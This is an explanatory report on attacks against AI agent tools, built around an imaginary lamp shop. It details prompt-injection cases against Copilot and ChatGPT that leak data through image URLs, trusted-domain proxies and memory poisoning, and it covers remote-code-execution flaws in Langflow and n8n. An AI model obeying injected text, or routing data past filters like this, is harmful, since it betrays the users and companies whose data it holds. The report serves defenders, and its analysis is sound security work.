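# Security flaws in AI agent orchestration tools, coding copilots and customer-service platforms

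## What are these tools, and what do they hold that an attacker wants?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as looking up an order or sending an email. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software and move information between internal systems, which requires access to mailboxes, databases and code. Anyone who can steer the agent, or break into the machine it runs on, gains the same access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, divides such a system into the model, its outside tools and data sources, a memory and a planning workflow, and warns that each component gives attackers another way in.

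Most companies use agents through one of three kinds of product. n8n is an orchestration tool, which is software for building and running agents and multi-step workflows. Its user draws a workflow on the screen as a chain of boxes. For example, an email arrives, a model classifies it, a database returns the customer's record, and a message goes to a colleague. The workflow's builder stores credentials in n8n (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity or grant access to a system), and n8n uses them to read and do whatever the connected services allow. It uses these credentials whether the workflow is triggered by an employee or by a stranger who sends an email.

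Claude Code is a coding copilot made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, with the developer's approval or, in some settings, without it. It runs under the developer's account, so unless the developer restricts it, it can open anything the developer can, including the keys to company servers that many developers keep in files on their laptops.

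ServiceNow, whose software runs the help desks of many large organizations, sells a support chatbot called Virtual Agent. Support chatbots answer a company's customers or staff by chat, email or phone. They can read help articles and personal records, open requests and change account details. They often reach those records through a powerful account of their own, and must then check in every conversation who they are serving and what that person may see.

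### A lamp shop with a support agent

An imaginary shop sells lamps online. Its only developer built a support agent in an orchestration tool that runs on a rented server, and uses a coding assistant on a laptop to maintain the code. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

1. The orchestration tool fetches the email and puts together a prompt, a single stretch of text that contains the shop's rules on refunds, a list of available tools and the email itself. It sends the prompt to the company that runs the model.
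2. The model returns text that asks for the order-lookup tool, with an order number. The orchestration tool runs the lookup in the shop's database, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back.
3. The model's next output calls for a refund of 60 euros, and the orchestration tool passes the request to the payment company.
4. In a last round the model writes a reply, which the orchestration tool sends to the customer.

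In this setup, the orchestration tool stores the credentials and uses them to act on the text the model produces. The model never holds a password. An attacker who wants the shop's money can therefore either steal the credentials or influence the text.

One of these credentials is an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the password. The shop's owner clicked "allow" once in the email service, and the orchestration tool has read and sent mail as the shop ever since. The developer's tools use two more credentials. One lets the build pipeline install each new version of the agent on the server. A build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is a set of automated jobs that test, review and publish code; GitHub Actions is a common one. The other credential lets the coding assistant read the shop's bug reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common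 standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

| Credential | Where it sits | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token for the support mailbox | Orchestration tool | Read all customer emails and write to customers as the shop |
| Key for the model provider | Orchestration tool | Use the model at the shop's expense |
| Password for the order database | Orchestration tool | Copy names, addresses and purchases |
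| Secret key for the payment company | Orchestration tool | Send refunds |
| Administrator's login to the orchestration tool | Developer's browser | Rewrite the agent and use everything in its store |
| Token for the code-hosting service | Developer's laptop | Change the agent's code |
| Token for the bug tracker | Coding assistant's settings | Read and write bug reports |
| Key that installs new versions on the server | Build pipeline | Run any program on the server |

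The administrator's login and the pipeline's key are the most valuable, because each leads to the four credentials in the orchestration tool's store. An attacker with the code-hosting token can reach them too, a little more slowly, if the pipeline publishes whatever arrives from the developer's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners single out this concentration of prompts, company data and secret keys as a reason agents attract attackers. They add that keys are easier to steal when an organization shares them among several agents or never changes them.

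In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security-testing company Bugcrowd, predicts that agents will become the most common target because people have given them "the crown jewels to everything". This is a forecast from someone who sells security services. Attackers' interest in credentials is older and better documented. Axios reports that 60% of the incidents the network company Cisco responded to in 2024 were attacks on identity, in which the intruder abuses an account or key.

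An attacker can influence the text a model reads without stealing anything. Anyone with an email account can write to the shop's support agent. Customers also enter names and delivery notes, which the model sees whenever it looks up an order, and the shop's staff write the help pages it consults. The coding assistant reads text from the developer, from people who file bug reports, and from strangers whose free software libraries come with documentation. Text can also pass from one tool to the other. When an odd email makes the support agent fail, the developer pastes that email into a bug report and asks the coding assistant to find the fault. The coding assistant, which can run commands on the developer's laptop, then reads the stranger's words.

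### Three families of flaw

Some of the flaws in these products are ordinary software errors of a kind that existed long before language models. The orchestration tool might let anyone who knows the web address open its editing page without logging in, or it might run text from outside as program code. The worst result is remote code execution, which means an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. At the lamp shop, an attacker could make the rented server run a program that copies the credential store. The shop can remove errors like these by installing a corrected version of the software.

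Prompt injection is a newer and harder problem. It is text that a model is given as material to read but follows as an instruction, such as an email that complains about a lamp and also tells the agent to refund somebody else's order. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

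SQL injection, the older flaw in that title, lets a visitor type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the shop's rules and the stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. Developers can mark the email as data rather than instructions, train the model to give the shop's rules priority, and filter out suspicious messages. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

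The remaining family consists of failures to check who is asking. Authentication means checking who someone is, and authorization means checking what that person may do. If an email claims to come from Anna, authentication establishes whether she sent it, and authorization establishes whether she may see order 1001. A missing login is also a failure to check, so this family overlaps with ordinary errors. It is best kept for software that asks for some proof of identity but accepts too little, or that mixes up the people it serves.

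The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate such failures with invented cases, one of which resembles the lamp shop. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information, but it checks permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, calls account functions that should require a fresh check for every request, and moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another case, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall's logs, because someone outside the IT group asked it to and its permissions allowed it.

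The patching agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own greater permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The lamp shop's agent would become one if it used its payment key, which can refund anyone, to pay a refund to a stranger. Confused deputies existed before language models, and programmers can normally fix them by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can guarantee that it will distinguish its employer's wishes from a stranger's.

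One email to the lamp shop shows how the families combine. The attacker complains about a lamp and slips in a request for the names and addresses on other people's orders. The model follows the injected request (prompt injection) and asks the lookup tool for those orders. The tool returns any order the agent requests because it checks only the agent's database password, and nothing checks which orders the sender may see. The agent then includes the addresses in its reply, which serves as the exfiltration channel. An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can leave a system, such as an image URL, a link, an email or a public comment.

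Suppose the developer also added a step that calculates partial refunds by running whatever code the model writes. This is an ordinary software error. The attacker can now use the same email to get the model to write a small program, which the server runs, and steal the four credentials in the store instead of a few addresses.

Fixing one flaw affects the damage more than the attack itself. If the lookup tool returned only orders that belong to a verified sender, the model would still follow the injected request, but the lookup would return only the attacker's own order. If the developer removed the code step and left the lookup alone, the credentials would be safe from this email, but the addresses would still leak. If the editing page had no login, the attacker could rewrite the agent's instructions directly, without an injection. David C passes on a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon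 Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The lamp shop's agent breaks this rule because its privileges don't drop when it opens an email.

### Exploited, demonstrated or exposed

A flaw's type does not show whether it has caused harm. A flaw counts as exploited if real attackers have used it, and as demonstrated if researchers have shown that it works. A system or its data counts as exposed if someone left it open to the public and no theft has been proven. If the lamp shop kept its customer emails at a web address without a password for three weeks, the emails would count as exposed, and the shop might never find out whether anyone had copied them.

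CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines what counts as exploitation. A failed attempt counts, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept (code that shows how an attack would work) do not count. A flaw listed as exploited is therefore one that somebody has tried to use, whether or not anyone lost data.

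Much of the public evidence comes from CVE records. A CVE number identifies a software flaw in a public catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The record usually includes a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10; 9.0 and above is critical. A flaw in a product that nobody uses can still score 10, because CVSS is "not a measure of risk", as the US National Vulnerability Database cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics*.

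The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) is a typical record. It describes a flaw in two ServiceNow products, Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API, and gives version numbers for both. ServiceNow wrote most of the record, as the catalogue lets software makers describe flaws in their own products. According to ServiceNow, someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do, which suggests that the software failed to check who was making a request. ServiceNow credits Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni with the discovery. It updated the systems it hosts for customers in October 2025, and the record appeared on 12 January 2026.

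ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 under version 4.0 of CVSS because an attacker could reach it over a network, with little difficulty and without any help from a victim. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* repeats that figure and has no score of its own under that version. The database's staff scored the flaw 9.8 under the older version 3.1, as Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) shows. Small differences between scores often reflect only who did the scoring and which version they used.

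The record's two entries on exploitation indicate that the flaw was demonstrated, with no reported attacks. ServiceNow chose the label "proof of concept", which the security company VulnCheck explains in *Understanding Exploit Maturity* as meaning that attack code exists and nobody has reported an attempt to use it. On 14 January 2026, CISA, one of the outside bodies that may add to a published record according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, entered "Exploitation: none". *Gathering Information About Exploitation*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, defines "none" as no evidence of attacks and no public proof of concept. The entries can both be right, because researchers regularly show a vendor a working attack that they do not publish.

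An entry of "None" does not rule out attacks, since CERT/CC concedes that analysts may not detect or hear of every one. CISA wants each such entry dated because the situation can change and the entry is not a prediction. The record also omits how the impersonation worked, how many customers ran the affected versions, and whether anyone had looked for earlier break-ins. ServiceNow did not have to supply those details. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an affected product, a type or cause, a prose description and one public reference.

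Some failures never get a CVE number. Under the same rules, a well-documented setting that an authorized user has changed should not normally count as a vulnerability, so there would be no CVE record if the lamp shop's developer switched off the login. Evading an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count either, which would seem to cover most new wordings that get past a prompt-injection filter. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE number in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so an attack that used either of these failures would not appear there.

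## How can text that an assistant reads make it send out private data?

To mark a stranger's text as data, developers use labels in the prompt to show where the company's rules, the user's request and a tool's output begin and end. These labels help but don't create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the labels can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize each label from a model's internal activity. They then labelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from a user, though it should have reported tool output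 if the models went by the label.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. The researchers had an agent summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file, and they varied only the words around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least resemblance to a user's request, and 70% of the time where it measured the most. The probes covered four small and medium-sized models, so larger ones may distinguish the roles better.

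Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows how an outsider's text can reach a model alongside private data. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when an employee asks a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The text a model is given when it writes an answer is called its context. The search selects passages by subject, regardless of who wrote them, so an email from outside the company can end up in the same context as a confidential contract.

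### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts without rerunning it. The attack had four stages.

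1. The attacker sends an employee an email that consists only of text. It passes Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, because the wording resembles ordinary office correspondence.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a subject it mentions. The researchers' email covered many routine subjects, so that some piece of it would match many different questions. Copilot's search places the matching piece in the context, next to the employee's own messages and files.
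3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image. It also leaves the email out of its answer, as the email requested, so the employee has no hint of where the odd answer came from.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image. The request for the image contains the full address, and the attacker's server records the data in it.

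Microsoft had two defenses against the last stage. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed some of the ways to write links and images in Markdown, the simple formatting language the model writes in. The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation. They found another in Teams that required no action from the victim. When the browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, Teams contacted the attacker's server.

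Aim Security reported the flaw, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made partial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. EchoLeak had been demonstrated, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

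On the day EchoLeak was published, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use is therefore too broad. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no specific action from the victim. In the earlier cases, he writes, the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious document, or the attacker could take only very restricted data. The term "zero-click" is accurate in that sense, although the victim still has to use Copilot.

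### The lethal trifecta

Five days later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that the attacker can control, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak depended on each of them.

If Copilot could read email from outside but no internal files or messages, the model would still follow the injected instructions and the image would still load. However, the image's address could contain only what was left in the context, including the conversation with the employee and the names of the employee and the company. Ravia lists all of these among the things EchoLeak could leak. Attackers could steal much less data, but Copilot would be useless for most of what companies buy it for.

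Removing the stranger's text works better. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, though they ran no experiments to test this. The restriction would also make Copilot less useful, because much office work consists of answering people outside the company. Strangers' text can also arrive in shared documents and web pages.

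With no way out, the model would still write the stolen data into an image address, but no request would leave the browser. The employee might see a broken image, and the attacker would receive nothing. Copilot would keep its access to both email and files, which helps explain why vendors prefer this repair. Willison lists leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Anthropic's Claude app and about a dozen other products between 2023 and 2025, and found that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. But the model remains as easy to steer as before, and the vendor has to find every route before an attacker does.

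The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An email can get the lamp shop's agent to refund a stranger even if the agent has no private data and no way to send data out, as long as it has a tool that can send money.

### The ways out

| Route | How the data leaves | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loads an image whose address contains the data | Loading no outside images, or only those from a short list of domains |
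| Link | The user clicks an address that contains the data | Removing outside links in every notation the page can display |
| Permitted domain | A trusted service fetches an address for the attacker and passes the data on | Taking such services off the list, or limiting what they fetch |
| The assistant's own web access | The provider's server opens an address that contains the data | Restricting the addresses an assistant may open, and checking every request |
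| Name lookup | A computer looks up a website name that contains the data | Allowing lookups only for approved names |
| Reply, email or public comment | The agent writes the data where the attacker can read it | Fixed recipients, human approval, and limits on what the agent may look up |

The EchoLeak researchers tried three of these routes in turn. They started with a link, replaced it with an image so that the victim didn't have to click, and then used a permitted domain so that the browser wouldn't block the image. Images are the most familiar route because browsers load them automatically. The security company Checkmarx found that image requests could also leak data from Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's Gemini.

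Controls in the user's browser don't apply when the assistant opens web pages itself. ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, began with an email containing hidden text. The agent, which had access to the user's Gmail account, looked for sensitive messages and then visited a web address containing what it had found. The visit came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests.

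Name lookups are a less obvious way to leak data. Before a computer can open a website, it looks up the site's address in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. That lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore read any data that an agent has put in the website's name, even if a firewall blocks the visit itself. This matters most for agents that can run commands, because many ordinary commands trigger a lookup.

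Replies are the hardest route to close because a support agent has to answer people. Even if the lamp shop blocks every image and link, its agent can still reveal customers' addresses in an email reply. Researchers have made customer-service agents hand over company records this way. The useful defence is to limit what the agent can look up for the person it is writing to.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and a third attack on Copilot

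In July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect prompt injection. They included marking untrusted text, detecting attacks, asking users for consent, and blocking "known data exfiltration methods" with fixed rules. A fixed rule is more dependable than a filter that tries to detect attacks from their wording, but it covers only the methods someone has already thought of. The security company Varonis later found three more attacks on Microsoft's assistants.

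Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Like many AI services, it accepted links that contained a prompt, and it ran the prompt as soon as the page opened. An attacker could write instructions into such a link and send it to the victim. After one click, Copilot used the victim's logged-in session to follow the instructions, and it sent personal details to the attacker's server by opening a web address that included them. A safeguard removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it checked only the first request, so the data got through intact when Copilot repeated the request.

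The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had just sent. In the demonstration, Copilot sent the user's name, then the location, then a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. Since the later instructions never appeared in the link, nobody could tell from the link alone what data the attacker was taking.

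The fix for EchoLeak could not have prevented Reprompt. It applied to a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Varonis says Reprompt did not affect, and it dealt with images and links in an answer, whereas in Reprompt Copilot opened the address itself. EchoLeak's instructions arrived as material that the model should not have followed, but Reprompt's opening instructions arrived as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from material would have carried them out. The error was in the web page, which treated a click on a link as if the user had typed the attacker's text. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, reported on 14 January that Microsoft had patched the flaw.

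SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) brought the method back to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an employee's access to company email, meeting notes and files is at stake. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains how he and his colleagues at Varonis combined three weaknesses:

1. Copilot's search page accepted a search query inside a link, and the model treated the query as instructions. A link on Microsoft's own domain could therefore tell it to search the victim's mailbox and put the result into an image address.
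2. A safeguard turned any web code in the model's answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as the model produces them, and the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran.
3. The content security policy still restricted images to permitted domains. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was among them, and its image search fetched whatever address it received. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker.

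In the researchers' test, the attacker's server recorded an email's subject line, which contained a login code. Taler argues that the attack needed every weakness, because without the link the assistant would receive no instruction, without the delay the safeguard would remove the image, and without Bing the browser would block the request.

Bing had been a visible risk for a year, since Ravia's account of EchoLeak included Copilot's list of permitted domains, and Bing's was on it. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams but left Bing, which could be used for the same purpose. The newer attack also differed from EchoLeak in using a link, so the attacker no longer had to get Copilot to retrieve an email, but the victim had to click once.

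Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, records that the company had fully fixed SearchLeak, that customers did not have to act and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which reflects that the attack requires a click. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

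In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another attack on Copilot Personal. A link would normally only fill in the question box and leave the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the address made the question run at once. Varonis learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why links could not run questions automatically. If the victim had connected a Gmail account, the attacker could make Copilot search it and send the contents out through its web access. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password.

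CoSnitch also included an attack that outlasted the session. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory. These would influence later conversations until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that attackers used it before then.

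## How do attackers take over the servers that run agent workflows?

The attacks on Copilot required steering a model and then finding a way to get the data out. An attacker who takes over the server that runs an agent can skip both steps, because the credentials are on that server.

The best-documented target is Langflow, a free, open-source orchestration tool whose workflows consist of boxes, like n8n's. IBM has owned it since acquiring the software company DataStax. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity report in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that attackers exploited only one Langflow flaw before 2026, then eleven more by late August of that year. All three work for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws.

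Langflow lets users write their own workflow components in Python and runs that code on the server. Langflow's *Security* documentation page warns that this code has full access to the server's files and network. Langflow also does not isolate users who share a server from one another. In an ordinary web shop, it would be a serious flaw if a visitor could run programs on the server, but Langflow gives its users this ability on purpose, so its safety depends on keeping everyone else out.

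Langflow servers hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and databases, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) by the research team at Sysdig, a cloud security company. Operators often store such keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. Any code running inside the program can read them.

Many of these servers are also easy to reach. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that teams set up Langflow, Flowise, n8n and similar tools throughout 2025 to try out agents. He said they put the tools at public addresses because somebody needed to show a workflow to a colleague, and afterwards nobody was responsible for updates. Until version 1.13.0 came out in October 2026, Langflow's automatic login was on by default and signed in every visitor as an administrator without asking for a password. The feature's description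 in the code included a warning to use it only for development, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) points out.

### A shared chatbot that ran strangers' code

CVE-2026-33017 was an error in Langflow's feature for sharing workflows. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) and Langflow's advisory describe the same mechanism.

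1. A user builds a workflow, for instance a simple chatbot, and turns on sharing so that other people can chat with it.
2. The chat page sends its requests to an endpoint, a web address at which a server accepts requests from other programs. This endpoint asks for no login. Its job is to load the saved workflow and prepare it to run.
3. The endpoint also accepts a complete workflow definition from the visitor. If a request contains one, Langflow uses it in place of the saved workflow.
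4. An attacker sends a definition that includes a box with Python code. Langflow executes the code while it is still assembling the workflow, and it uses no sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what code can reach).
5. The code now has all of Langflow's own permissions. It can read the credentials, copy files or download further programs.

The attacker needed the identifier of a shared workflow, which often appears in the link people share. If automatic login was on, an attacker without an identifier could sign in as an administrator and create a shared workflow, according to the copy of the advisory in *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws.

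Langflow had fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. The advisory's author explains on HackerNoon that the two flaws are distinct because the endpoint for shared workflows has to work without a login. The advisory therefore recommended that the endpoint run only saved workflows and refuse any workflow definition a visitor sends.

On 10 February 2026, Levin's company, depthfirst, published its account, which outlined a working attack. Langflow's advisory appeared on 17 March at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig put decoy servers with the vulnerable software online. The first attack reached them at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

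OSV's copy of the advisory, last changed eleven minutes after publication, contains a complete working example of the attack. The attackers therefore had much less to work out than Sysdig suggests when it stresses that no public attack code existed at the time and that they built their own from the advisory's description. The 20 hours are better evidence of how little time operators had than of the attackers' skill.

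Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four of them, probably used by one operator, sent an identical test that only checked whether code would run. The fifth listed the server's files and tried to install a second program. The sixth copied the environment variables and searched for databases and files of secrets. The fifth and sixth sent what they found to the same server, so they may also have belonged to one operator. CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-33017, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March, but the keys that Sysdig saw attackers take came from decoys.

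Operators who updated quickly could still be vulnerable. According to Penligent, a security vendor's blog, public sources suggested that version 1.8.2 contained the fix. On 26 March the security company JFrog reported that it could still break into that version in tests. Version 1.9.0, which fixed the flaw, came out on 14 April, four weeks after the advisory. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), now lists 1.8.2 as affected.

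### The other exploited Langflow flaws

Most of the dates in the last column are when VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. For CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769, VulnCheck's decoys recorded an earlier attack.

| Flaw | Cause | Fix | First known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function that checks users' code ran it without requiring a login | Version 1.3.0 | 12 April 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow did not properly check which website a request came from | Update of December 2025 | 23 January 2026 |
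| CVE-2026-0770 | The code-checking function accepted program parts from an untrusted source | None as of 27 July 2026 | 14 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | The name of an uploaded file could direct it to any folder on the server | Version 1.9.0 or 1.10.0 (accounts differ) | 20 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0769 | A function for custom boxes ran text from outside as code | None when published in January 2026 | 23 June 2026 |
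| CVE-2026-55255 | A user could get around permission checks by changing an identifier | Not given by VulnCheck | 26 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gave any caller an administrator's access, and the code-checking function then ran the caller's code | Version 1.10.1 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | The code-checking function ran submitted text as code | Unconfirmed | By 31 August 2026 |

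Attacks can begin before a flaw is listed as exploited. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-5027 on 8 June, nineteen days after an intruder had used it to enter one of VulnCheck's own decoys. CISA tends to be slower. It listed CVE-2025-34291 on 21 May 2026, four months after VulnCheck, and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government notice, told users about the attacks on 29 May. A company that waited for either agency before installing the fix, which had been available since December, could have been under attack since January.

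Three Langflow flaws became public before a fix was available. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, reported CVE-2026-0768 to Langflow's maintainers in July 2025. It asked for an update in September and for the fix in October, then warned in December that it would publish. It published the flaw on 9 January 2026 in *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), where its only advice was to restrict access to the product. Zero Day Initiative (2026) gives the same history for CVE-2026-0769. According to AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)*, CVE-2026-0770 still had no patch on 27 July. CISA had listed it as exploited six days earlier.

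Even after attacks exploiting CVE-2026-0768 began, it was unclear which versions of Langflow were vulnerable. Langflow's developers tightened its checks on custom code on 1 September but did not confirm that this fixed the flaw, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* lists 1.4.2 as the last affected version, which would mean that only old installations were at risk.

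### What the attack counts measure

About 7,000 Langflow servers were open to the internet in June 2026, according to Censys data reported by The Stack. Censys scans the internet for reachable machines, and its figure does not measure how many of these servers had a particular flaw. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* nevertheless says the flaw lets attackers run code on 7,000 exposed servers. VulnCheck looked for active, vulnerable machines and found hundreds.

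VulnCheck also counted more than 15,000 successful attacks that used CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 or CVE-2026-5027. It recorded them on what it calls canaries, which are real but deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow that it runs as decoys. The count therefore measures how often attackers used these methods against the decoys, and one automated scanner can produce many of the attacks. SecurityWeek's summary describes 15,000 attacks on "Langflow instances", which readers could easily mistake for break-ins at companies.

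In the first days of attacks on CVE-2026-0768, VulnCheck saw more than 360 attempts against its decoys in the United Kingdom, mainly from Russian IP addresses. The security company CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses try to exploit CVE-2026-33497 between 19 and 31 August (*CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). This flaw lets a stranger read files from the server, including the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who has the key can forge a token and act as another user. Updating Langflow stops the leak, but a stolen key still works, so CrowdSec tells operators to update and then replace the key.

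Reiter and colleagues also followed two intruders for weeks after they broke into the decoys. One entered on 20 May through CVE-2026-5027 and installed remote-control software. On 30 May a program that collects credentials ran for about 20 seconds and sent its results to an outside server. The intruder still had a connection to the decoy on 8 June.

The other intruder got into a different decoy through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April, and on 29 May started a program that mines cryptocurrency at the server owner's expense. In June the intruder switched off the system's audit log, came back through CVE-2026-0769 and used the machine to search for more targets. VulnCheck thinks both intruders wanted money.

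*Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers were after credentials. They looked for keys to Langflow, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, for SSH access (a way to log in to other machines remotely) and for the history of commands typed on the server. Sysdig, VulnCheck and CrowdSec document thefts and attempts in detail, but none names a company that lost data through Langflow. Decoy servers are useful for showing what attackers want, but they cannot show how many real servers attackers have stolen data from.

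### Other ways into an orchestration server

The competing tool n8n has had flaws with different causes. In CVE-2026-21858, a workflow step that expected an uploaded file did not check that the visitor had uploaded one, so someone without an account could make it read a file already on the server. Researchers showed that the stolen files could be enough to forge an administrator's login and then run programs. CVE-2025-68613 involved expressions, the small formulas that users put in a workflow, for instance to insert a customer's name into an email. n8n evaluates expressions as code, and an attacker whose account allowed editing workflows could write one that escaped the restrictions on that code.

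Programmers use the LangChain and LangGraph libraries to write agents in code. Their flaws involved deserialization, the step that turns saved text back into working parts of a program. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a label, and in CVE-2025-68664 it failed to neutralize the same label in data from outside. That data could include a model's output, so an attack might begin with a prompt injection. LangGraph saves an agent's progress so that it can resume later. CVE-2025-67644 let an attacker tamper with the database query that retrieves this saved state, and CVE-2026-28277 allowed a manipulated state to run as code when it was loaded. An attacker can combine the two by using the first flaw to supply the manipulated state.

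Flowise, another tool for drawing workflows, had the flaw most similar to Langflow's. In CVE-2025-59528, it took the text a user entered as settings for an MCP connection and ran it as code.

### Why the same errors recur

Langflow's maintainers regard the risk as part of the product. In their documentation, they describe user permissions as a usability aid rather than a security barrier, and they make the operator responsible for isolating the server and protecting customer-facing interfaces. In their view, leaving a Langflow server unprotected on the public internet is the operator's mistake.

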